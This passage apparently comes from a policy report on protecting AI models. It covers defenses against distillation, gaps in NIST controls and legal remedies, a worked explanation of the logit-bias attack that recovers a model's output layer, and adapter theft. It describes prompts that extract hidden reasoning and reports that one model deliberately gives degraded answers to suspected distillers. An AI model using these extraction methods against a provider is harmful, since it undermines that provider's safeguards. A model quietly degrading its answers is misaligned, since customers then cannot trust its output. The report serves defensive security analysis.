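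Anthropic's main countermeasure, described in its developer help page *Preserved thinking*, ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. When a program returns a trace, the API checks that the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the tools and the earlier messages are unchanged. If any have been edited, the API returns an error, or drops the trace if the developer has chosen that option. On four recent models, Claude can read a trace only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller whose account is banned can't carry its collected transcripts to a new one. OpenAI also drops traces after an edit and stops its older models from reading the traces of its newest two, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

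Legitimate programs routinely edit earlier messages. A coding assistant may summarize the start of a long conversation to save space, or add a tool halfway through. Anthropic offers its own ways of doing both, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. Dropping the trace instead can make the model produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

To limit the disruption, Anthropic at first applied the check only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw most of the abuse. This did not cover distillers with older accounts. The check applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

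The second layer is a two-stage classifier trained to recognize and block attempts to extract reasoning. These attempts are often indirect. KultureGeek mentions requests to translate the previous reasoning into another language or to reproduce it between tags. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack the classifier, then fixed the bypasses the teams found.

### The results so far

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, puts the reduction in harvested reasoning tokens at around 90 to 99 percent. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic also claims a false positive rate below 0.1 percent and compares the robustness of these defenses to that of its safeguards against bioweapons.

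Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform, and no outsider has audited them. It can presumably count only the extraction it recognizes, so an undetected method would make the reduction look larger than it is. The count also excludes ordinary answers, so a distiller who collected a million finished programs instead of traces would not affect the headline figure.

Anthropic called the evidence early. KultureGeek reports that the company admits it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defenses. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company also does not know how long they will hold against new techniques.

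Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. This makes repeated probing expensive, but innocent customers can also be charged when the filters block their requests by mistake. Even with a low false positive rate, a large share of the blocked requests may be legitimate, because distillers may send only a small share of the traffic. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are extraction attempts, and that the filter catches them all and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest. It then blocks 1,000 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests. At a rate of 0.01 percent, it would wrongly block about 100. Anthropic has published only the upper limit of its false positive rate.

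The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* notes that Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A provider with less money might have been slower to give up that revenue.

On November 20, OpenAI reported its own results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Automated attackers trying to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable reports that the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. At the rates for earlier prompts, July's 16,000 requests would have produced about 8,600 traces before the change and 32 after it. The difference matters because the Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on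 o1's output started with about 5,000 answers. However, OpenAI, like Anthropic, ran the test itself.

It is less clear how much a distiller loses without the traces. OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on what customers normally see, which includes summaries of the reasoning. The first student usually did better on cybersecurity tasks after the initial fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only with the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better with smaller budgets, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO. OpenAI still concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The result also suggests that visible answers are quite valuable to a developer with the resources to keep training.

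### Altered answers and watermarks

The agencies' second recommendation is to degrade the answers a distiller receives. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 already does something like this when it faces a distillation attempt, concealing how it reaches its answer and being deliberately unhelpful. A distiller may train on slightly bad answers for weeks, whereas one whose account is banned knows at once and opens another.

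Altered answers are the hardest of these defenses to justify to customers. A customer who gets an error message can complain or rewrite the request, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may use it in a product or a medical study. The provider can't warn customers without also warning distillers. The Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they buy, so altered answers may mislead trusting customers more often than they mislead careful distillers.

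A watermark leaves the quality of the answers more or less intact and provides evidence later. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two at each step of the text, and the model slightly favors the words in one half. Readers notice nothing, but a student trained on enough of this text can pick up a weak form of the same preference. The provider then collects *n* tokens from the suspected student, counts the number *g* that fall in the favored half, and calculates

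$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

An unrelated model should have a *z*-score close to zero. If a student picks favored tokens 51 percent of the time, 100,000 tokens give a *z*-score of about 6.3, which is very unlikely to occur by chance if the tokens are roughly independent. A distiller can weaken the signal by having another model paraphrase the answers or by mixing in other data. A positive result also doesn't prove who collected the text, since the student's developer may have found it on the open web. Accidental fingerprints, such as Kimi K3 introducing itself as Claude, leave the same uncertainty.

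### The nearest controls in the catalog

Nearly every one of these defences resembles a control in SP 800-53. The high baseline includes the general controls but omits those most relevant to distillation.

| Defense | Nearest control | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | IA-12, identity proofing | Yes |
| Watching accounts for odd behavior | AC-2(12), account monitoring for atypical usage | Yes |
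| Withholding reasoning traces | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Yes |
| Limiting bulk collection | AC-23, data mining protection | No |
| Altered answers | SC-30, concealment and misdirection | No |
| A decoy model for suspected distillers | SC-26, decoys | No |
| Watermarks | SI-20, tainting | No |
| Shared intelligence | PM-16, threat awareness program | No (organization-wide control) |

AC-23 looks the most promising control against distillation, but NIST's discussion restricts it to information that resides in the organization's data stores. The control requires techniques "to detect and protect against unauthorized data mining". NIST's examples include limiting the number and frequency of queries and alerting staff to unusual ones, which anti-distillation teams already do. The organization specifies which "data storage objects" the control protects, and NIST gives database records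 and fields as examples.

AC-23 offers suitable techniques for limiting distillation, but it applies them to stored data, and a model's answers don't exist until a customer asks for them. Extending the control to the weights, on the grounds that they are stored data and each prompt extracts a little of what they contain, stretches its wording too far. A database query returns an existing record, while an inference server computes new text from the weights and never returns the weights themselves. An assessor who found AC-23 protecting the customer database, and nothing limiting the bulk purchase of answers, would therefore have no reason to fail the system.

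Under SI-20, an organization embeds data or capabilities in its systems to find out whether its data "has been exfiltrated or improperly removed". The standard example is a false e-mail address in a database, which reveals a theft when somebody writes to it. A watermark in a model's answers works on the same principle. But SI-20 fits distillation poorly, because the provider deliberately sends the answers to a paying customer, who does nothing improper until training begins. Even if SI-20 were read broadly enough to cover this case, it would help to prove distillation rather than prevent it.

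SC-26 calls for components "specifically designed to be the target of malicious attacks". A provider could build one by setting up a weak model and secretly sending suspected distillers' queries to it. The control doesn't cover the more common practice of changing the real model's answers.

The SC-30 control is broad enough to cover defenses against distillation. It requires concealment and misdirection techniques "to confuse and mislead adversaries" but lets the organization choose them. A provider could choose to alter its responses to suspected distillers, but it could also choose only to randomize network addresses, which is closer to what NIST had in mind, and pass its assessment with no defense against distillation.

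The high baseline includes controls that partly address distillation. IA-12 requires an organization to verify the identity of users who need accounts, and IA-12(4), which only the high baseline selects, requires it to do so in person. Taken literally, this would apply to API customers, but a commercial provider would almost certainly tailor it out, and a distiller who gave their real identity would pass anyway. AC-2(12) covers atypical use of accounts, but the average account in Anthropic's February report did not show unusually high use.

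AC-4 probably covers the theft of hidden reasoning. It requires the organization to enforce its own policy on where information may flow. If the policy bars customers from seeing reasoning traces, but a customer can get them by editing an old message, an assessor would have to fail the system. The system would not fail for sending customers ordinary answers, because that is the purpose of the service.

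### A control for model outputs

SP 800-53 lacks a control against distillation from a model's ordinary answers, and NIST could add this one: "Monitor requests to [organization-defined models] across all accounts for [organization-defined signs] of bulk collection for training another model, and restrict the outputs available to those accounts within [organization-defined time period]." An assessor could test it by running a small mock distillation campaign from a few dozen accounts and checking whether the provider detects it.

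The control would have to refer to signs of distillation, because the provider cannot see what the customer intends. A distiller who spread the work thinly enough would stay below any threshold that honest customers could tolerate. The control would therefore make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI claim to have done.

Two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22. The bill would have NIST and industry define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. It sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they are developed, but not for developing them.

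### Resellers, other platforms and other countries

Some distillation is beyond the reach of SP 800-53 controls, most clearly when an intermediary buys a model's answers and resells them. Tom's Hardware cites a report in which Anthropic described Moonshot relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those requests were ordinary questions from ordinary users, so their content need not have looked like a distillation campaign, but Moonshot could still have kept every answer as training data. A provider can look for the accounts behind such a relay, but it cannot use settings on its own servers to recover answers that someone else has already stored.

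If Anthropic blocks a distiller's request, the same prompt may work on GPT or Gemini, and a student model can learn from several teachers. Anthropic can tell Google and OpenAI what it has seen, but it does not control their defenses.

Distillation is easier to defend against on cloud platforms, because a developer can build some protections into the product that its partners host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, each with its own accounts and system boundary, and Anthropic has extended its checks on reasoning traces to all three. OpenAI is trying to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as the versions it hosts itself. Identity checks and logs still depend partly on the partner's cooperation, which a contract can require.

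### Copyright, trade secrets, contract and computer fraud

When controls fail, a provider might sue, but none of the available laws fits distillation well. Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, discusses four of them.

Copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Anthropic therefore has no copyright to enforce in text that Claude writes on its own. If a customer's prompt adds enough human creativity for the text to be protected, the customer would seem to have the better claim to it. Anthropic also persuaded a court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully obtained books was fair use, a ruling that does not help a company that wants to stop others from training on text.

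Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it applies more readily to an employee who copies internal documents than to a customer who reads answers sold to the public. Tiwari sees a possible basis for a claim in *Compulife v. Newman*, where the defendants used a bot to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that taking it by bot could be improper. A distiller is in a stronger position than those defendants because it pays for each request and has express permission to send it. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts that developers have described.

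A provider's most direct defence against distillation is its contract with customers. The big providers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs they receive, but the ban binds only customers who accepted the terms. A company that buys the outputs from a broker or gets them through an intermediary may not have broken any contract with the provider.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorized access to computers. Tiwari argues that a customer with a valid key and a paid subscription has authorization, whatever the customer does with the answers. LawAI agrees that not every breach of a provider's terms is theft, but it thinks that using false identities or otherwise getting around access limits could support a claim under the Act. The reported campaigns look more like LawAI's example than Tiwari's, because they relied on fraudulent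 accounts and proxies. Of the four laws, the Act probably gives a US provider its best chance against these campaigns, though the provider would still have to collect from a defendant in China.

### Washington's plans

In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios wrote that the government would share information with US developers about distillation attempts, help companies coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he also conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals. This concession weakens the usual talk of theft. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would worry any Chinese developer.

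H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, goes further. As Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in April, the bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy US models, and consider putting them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or sanctioning them under the president's emergency economic powers. It also encourages a center where companies and the government can share information about distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to send the bill to the full House. It had not become law by November 15, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. A Senate bill on the same subject, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), went to the Banking Committee in August.

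Sanctions could hurt companies that need American chips, customers or investors. They are less likely to stop the requests, since the accused companies already get access through intermediaries despite a ban. Identifying the right targets would also take better evidence than the advisory's entry on DeepSeek, which contains impossible dates. Both bills leave out US companies that distill one another's models. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports a claim by China's commerce ministry that US companies have "extensively distilled Chinese models".

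### The case for leaving distillation alone

Distillation was an accepted research method long before it became a national security problem. Techzine traces it to work by Rich Caruana's team in 2006. In 2019, Hugging Face used it to make DistilBERT, a language model that is 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster than Google's BERT and keeps 97 percent of its performance. Such models let people without a data center use and study AI. In October 2024, OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distill its models through its API and giving them instructions. The agencies also call the technique legitimate and useful.

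A company that defends its own training as fair use is poorly placed to object on principle when a competitor trains on its models' answers. US developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, according to KultureGeek. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught.

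Anthropic and OpenAI object to distillation more on grounds of safety than of ownership. They argue that a student model can acquire a teacher's skill at hacking or biology without its safeguards. Anthropic cites GLM-5.3 as an example and accuses its developer, the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), of distilling the cyber skills of US models. According to The Tribune, a US government center assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weights model to date. The concern is serious, but it applies to any developer that releases a dangerous model without safeguards, including one that never distilled another company's model. A rule on releasing such models would address it more directly than a rule on distillation.

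Tiwari still wants a federal law against large-scale extraction designed to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, benchmarking and interoperability testing. Courts would identify the offense by its volume, pattern and purpose. Providers already use volume and pattern to find distillers, but they also block some innocent customers. A court could at least compel a company within its jurisdiction to produce its training records, which would show the purpose.

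## Recovering a model's output layer through its API

Distillation gives an API customer text to train on, but none of the original model's weights. In 2024, two research groups showed that a customer could also work out some of those weights from numbers the API returned with its text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. They had OpenAI's permission, but any customer could have sent the same requests.

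### From logits back to weights

A language model's last layer starts from the hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the text so far. It multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns. The result is one raw score, or logit, per token:

$$z = Wh$$

The software then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

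The model's width, *d*, is usually a few thousand, far less than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Each list of logits is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, so all the lists the model can produce lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace of a much larger space.

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and *d* = 2 shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose the last layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

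and three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker sees neither *W* nor the hidden states, only the three lists of logits, which form the columns of

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mix of the first two columns, so the attacker can conclude that *d* is 2.

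With thousands of columns, an attacker needs the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that writes *Q* as a product *UΣV*ᵀ. Its singular values measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The toy matrix has singular values of about 6.71, 5.48 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is 2. Computers round numbers, so values that should be zero come out tiny instead, and Carlini and colleagues find the width by looking for the sharpest drop in the singular values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of significant values rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stayed there.

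The attacker can also recover *W* in a scrambled form. The first two columns of *Q* are

$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows the matrix on the left but neither of the two on the right. The attacker's version still preserves some of *W*'s structure. In both matrices, the third token's row is the sum of the first two rows, and the fourth is the first minus the second. For a real model, the attacker uses all the responses, keeps the *d* largest singular values, and computes *UΣ*. This product equals *WG* for some unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix *G*.

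An attacker cannot recover *W* exactly by sending more queries. A developer could change a model's other layers so that all its hidden states are rotated, then apply the reverse rotation to *W*, and the model would return the same logits for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that this holds for the usual transformer designs, including those that normalize their hidden states.

### Getting the logits out of a restricted API

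No commercial API returned full lists of logits. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the server added to a token's logit, for up to 300 tokens. Developers used the bias to forbid certain words or steer an answer.

Each feature is harmless enough alone, but together they exposed every logit. The attacker finds the likeliest token, *R*, and then adds a large bias *B* to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside *R*. For each biased token *i*,

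$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where *y* stands for the log probability that the API returns. If *B* is 100, *y*ᵢ is −1.4 and *y*ᵣ is −95.4, then token *i*'s logit is 6 below that of *R*. The attacker repeats this with the next four tokens. At four tokens per request, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests for each prompt. Finding only the width is much cheaper, because the logits of slightly more than *d* tokens are enough.

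The attacker learns only the differences between logits, since softmax cancels any amount added to all of them. This can make the data look one dimension wider than the model. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) puts the limit at *d* dimensions for logits and *d* + 1 for log probabilities, where *d* is the model's width. Subtracting the average from each list of log probabilities removes the extra dimension.

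Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for stricter APIs. If the API returns only the top token's log probability, the attacker can lower another token's logit by 1 and calculate that token's probability from how much the top token's probability rises. If the API returns no log probabilities, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias needed gives the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. The most efficient version of this attack needs 3.7 requests per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack on an API that returns five log probabilities.

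### What the researchers recovered

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were in service on January 1, 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
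| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. To measure the error, they found the matrix *G* that best aligned their copy with OpenAI's real weights. The typical remaining error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. They then deleted the data.

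In those tests, the attack's estimate of the width was exact or off by one for five of the six open models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision that model's hidden states use only 757 directions. The method therefore measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its developer chose.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses would have inflated the measurement. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo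 used about that many at a time. The measurement supports only an upper limit of 4,650 on the width, and OpenAI never publicly confirmed the estimates of the width or the number of weights.

### One layer out of many

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its output layer has about 1.05 billion weights. An attacker who recovered the layer would have 1.5 percent of the model, or 2.1 of its 140 gigabytes.

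An attacker cannot run a model with only its last layer, because the other 98.5 percent of the weights compute the hidden states that the layer needs. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for what they recovered. However, a competitor would learn the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size, and the layer might make other attacks easier. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to a model's output layer, without running the model, to study how it selects vocabulary. An attacker who has only *WG* could not do this reliably, because the unknown *G* distorts the directions that the SVD produces.

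The last layer is exposed because it only multiplies and adds, and because it turns *d* numbers into a much longer list. Earlier layers apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs are not weighted sums of a few fixed columns. Each of them also passes on only *d* numbers, so an attacker has no extra outputs in which to find a pattern. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer. Researchers have recovered whole networks by other methods, but those networks were small and simple and accepted any numbers as input, whereas a language model accepts only tokens.

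*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies, in theory, when an attacker could efficiently copy a simplified class of language models by querying them. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds a similar low-rank pattern in the logits of real models over longer stretches of text, not just the next token. Both describe a model's behavior without recovering the weights of its deeper layers, so an attack based on these results would be closer to distillation than to stealing the weight file.

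### Recognizing a model by its logits

A model's subspace also works as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2024 that one full list of logits was enough to tell a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of a small Pythia model from the checkpoints just before and after it. Customers could use this to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer or replaced the model. However, an impostor can extract the subspace through the API and produce fake logits that fit it.

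*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a fingerprint that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current models normalize the hidden state before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on the surface of a sphere. *W* stretches the sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. The researchers tested outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, and each output was closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced it.

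Anyone who worked out the ellipse from a model's outputs would also learn more about *W*, leaving only a rotation unknown. But the cost of the queries grows faster than the cube of the model's width. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They would have cost over $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B at GPT-4 Turbo prices. Fitting the ellipse for a model that size would then take thousands of years on 64 processors, according to what the researchers call a rough extrapolation. They tested the extraction only on small models, and the values recovered from one with a million weights were close to the true ones.

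A developer whose weight files have been stolen could use the ellipse to identify the stolen model. If the thief offers the model through an API that returns log probabilities, the developer can check them against the original model's ellipse. The check fails if the thief has retrained the model even slightly or if the API returns only text. It also does not detect a model distilled from the original, which has its own ellipse.

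### What providers changed

Google changed its API after the researchers disclosed the attack, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, according to the web page that accompanies *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's API still lets users apply a logit bias to influence which token the model picks, but it now reports the log probabilities as they were before the bias.

This broke some legitimate programs. Developers who wanted the model's confidence in specific answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test, had given those tokens a bias of 100 so that only they would appear in the top five. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked for a way around the change. Another noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the API could now return the top 20 tokens. An unlikely answer may still not be among them.

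OpenAI still offers logit bias, so the slower attack that needs no log probabilities may remain possible. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this attack would cost about $16,000 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with about $500 using log probabilities. They noted that once someone publishes a model's subspace, anyone else can recover full lists of logits with far fewer queries. Removing logit bias would stop every attack they knew of, but developers use it to block unwanted words.

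Carlini and colleagues describe other defenses, each with a drawback. Adding noise to the logits makes them less accurate for honest customers. Capping the number of biased requests per prompt requires the provider to track queries across all accounts, since an attacker can open many. A provider can also pad the last layer with extra random dimensions. In one test, GPT-2 Small was padded so that it would appear to an attacker to be 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

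Most providers have chosen a simpler defense, which is to withhold log probabilities. According to Finlayson and colleagues, by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave customers log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Without them, outsiders cannot use a model's subspace or ellipse to check which model a provider is running. Finlayson and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the benefits of such checks outweighed the harm to providers, who lose little when a customer learns a model's width. That seems right for the attacks known so far.

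Log probabilities can also leak information about a model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers given only a model's top 20 logits did better than chance at predicting details of the input that the question was not about. This gives providers a privacy reason to restrict logits even if they don't mind revealing the last layer.

### Correct outputs and SI-15

SI-15, information output filtering, looks like the closest control in SP 800-53 to this attack. SPARTA, a database of attacks on spacecraft, reproduces the control's text in its entry *SI-15*. The control requires an organization to validate the output of the programs it names to ensure that the information is "consistent with the expected content". NIST does not include SI-15 in any of its baselines.

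This might suggest an "unselected control" verdict, because a developer could fill in the control's blank with its inference server, declare that log probabilities shifted by a customer's logit bias are not expected content, and block them.

But SI-15 does not require the developer to make that declaration. It has the developer fill in only the names of programs, and it does not explain how to decide what content to expect. Before March 2024, OpenAI's documentation listed log probabilities and a logit bias as features, and the API provided both correctly, so an assessor comparing the output with the documentation would have found no fault. A developer could use SI-15 to enforce a limit on logits only if it already knew about the attack and had written the limit itself.

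NIST's discussion of SI-15, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings*, also describes a different kind of attack. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field and the program returns records that it should not. A filter can recognize such a response as "extraneous content" and block it. In the attack on the output layer, every response contains what an honest customer might have requested. The attacker recovers the weights only by combining thousands of responses on another computer, which works because the numbers are accurate. In the version that worked best, Carlini and colleagues recovered each logit to about 23 bits of precision, far more than anyone needs to see whether a model is fairly sure of its answer.

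Other controls in the catalog are relevant but don't require a fix. SI-10, in the high baseline, has the organization check that inputs are valid, but a bias of 100 is a valid input. CM-7, also in the high baseline, limits a system to essential functions, but a provider that sells log probabilities to developers can reasonably call them essential. AC-23, on data mining, fits this attack better than it fits distillation, because the attacker recovers a version of numbers that the provider stores. But it lets the organization choose its own techniques, so a provider could pass its assessment by limiting queries per account, even though an attacker could spread the work over many accounts.

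SP 800-53 has no control for this attack. NIST could add one as the first enhancement to SI-15, which currently has none: "Limit the precision and adjustable settings of outputs from [organization-defined models] so that [organization-defined number] of queries are not enough to recover [organization-defined model parameters]." An assessor could run the published attack on a test server and compare the recovered last layer with the real one, which the provider has. The test would cover only known attacks, so the provider would have to repeat it when researchers find better ones.

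Such a control would not be urgent, because it would protect 1.5 percent of the weights in a model like Llama 3 70B, and most providers already meet it by returning no log probabilities. It would matter more if someone found a way to recover deeper layers, or if customers persuaded providers to return log probabilities again.

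## Theft of fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies

Querying an API yields at most a small part of a model's weights. A thief who can reach a developer's storage can take much more, and may not need the full weight file. Developers keep smaller files derived from it, such as compressed copies that are cheaper to run and adapters that hold only the changes from a later round of training. These are easier to smuggle out than the original, and some are worth nearly as much.

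### How small an adapter can be

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. The developer freezes an original weight matrix *W*, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product to *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 weights, or 0.4 percent of the original. Their product is the same size as *W*, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of *A*.

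Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one fine-tune of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They used rank-4 adapters on only two of the matrices in each layer. A company can therefore keep one base model in accelerator memory and serve a hundred customized versions of it. The hundred adapters would total 3.5 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

An adapter can hold less than a full fine-tune, but it often holds enough to match one. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind on very large ones. In reinforcement learning they kept up even at rank 1, which for Llama-3.1-8B means 3 million weights, or 6 megabytes. The likely reason is that a right-or-wrong grade gives the model only about one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero,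 the version of R1 made by reinforcement learning alone, on 5.3 million attempts, so by this estimate the model absorbed at most 0.66 megabytes. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally.

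*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The numbers control how some fixed random matrices change the model's weights, and many of the model's weight matrices share the same numbers. No limit on outgoing data could stop a thief from taking the 26 bytes, though the thief would also need the code that generates the random matrices.

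The gain from 76 to 91 percent probably overstates how much the 13 trained numbers improve the model. In another experiment in the paper, the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from the test setup. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is better evidence. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2 after full fine-tuning.

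### What an adapter is worth

An adapter is worth most to someone who already has the base model. If a law firm fine-tunes an open model such as Llama on its own documents, the adapter is the only secret part, and a thief can download the rest for free. If the base model is secret, the thief can't run the adapter until they also get a copy of the base, because the adapter only records changes to the base's weights.

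A full fine-tune of an open model can also shrink a great deal. *BitDelta* (2024) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and stores only the sign of each difference, plus one scale for each matrix. This compresses a fine-tune with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to about 9 in roughly ten minutes. With the scales adjusted, the compressed versions scored within one or two points of the original fine-tunes on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

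A stolen fine-tune may also let an attacker infer whether a particular record was in its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies this attack, known as membership inference. It reports that penalizing large weights during training, a common remedy for memorization, made no significant difference to the risk.

Some attackers copy an adapter without accessing its file. *VeilTune* (2026) examines three protocols for fine-tuning a developer's hidden model on a customer's private data. In all three, the customer could collect intermediate results and use them to train a copy of the adapter. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copies adapted image models by querying them. Both attacks resemble distillation, and the catalog's controls have much the same limits against them.

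### Quantized copies

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. In a simple version, the software divides the range of a small group of weights into evenly spaced levels and records the nearest level for each weight. If the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.3172 becomes 0.3. Four bits are enough for 16 levels. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35.

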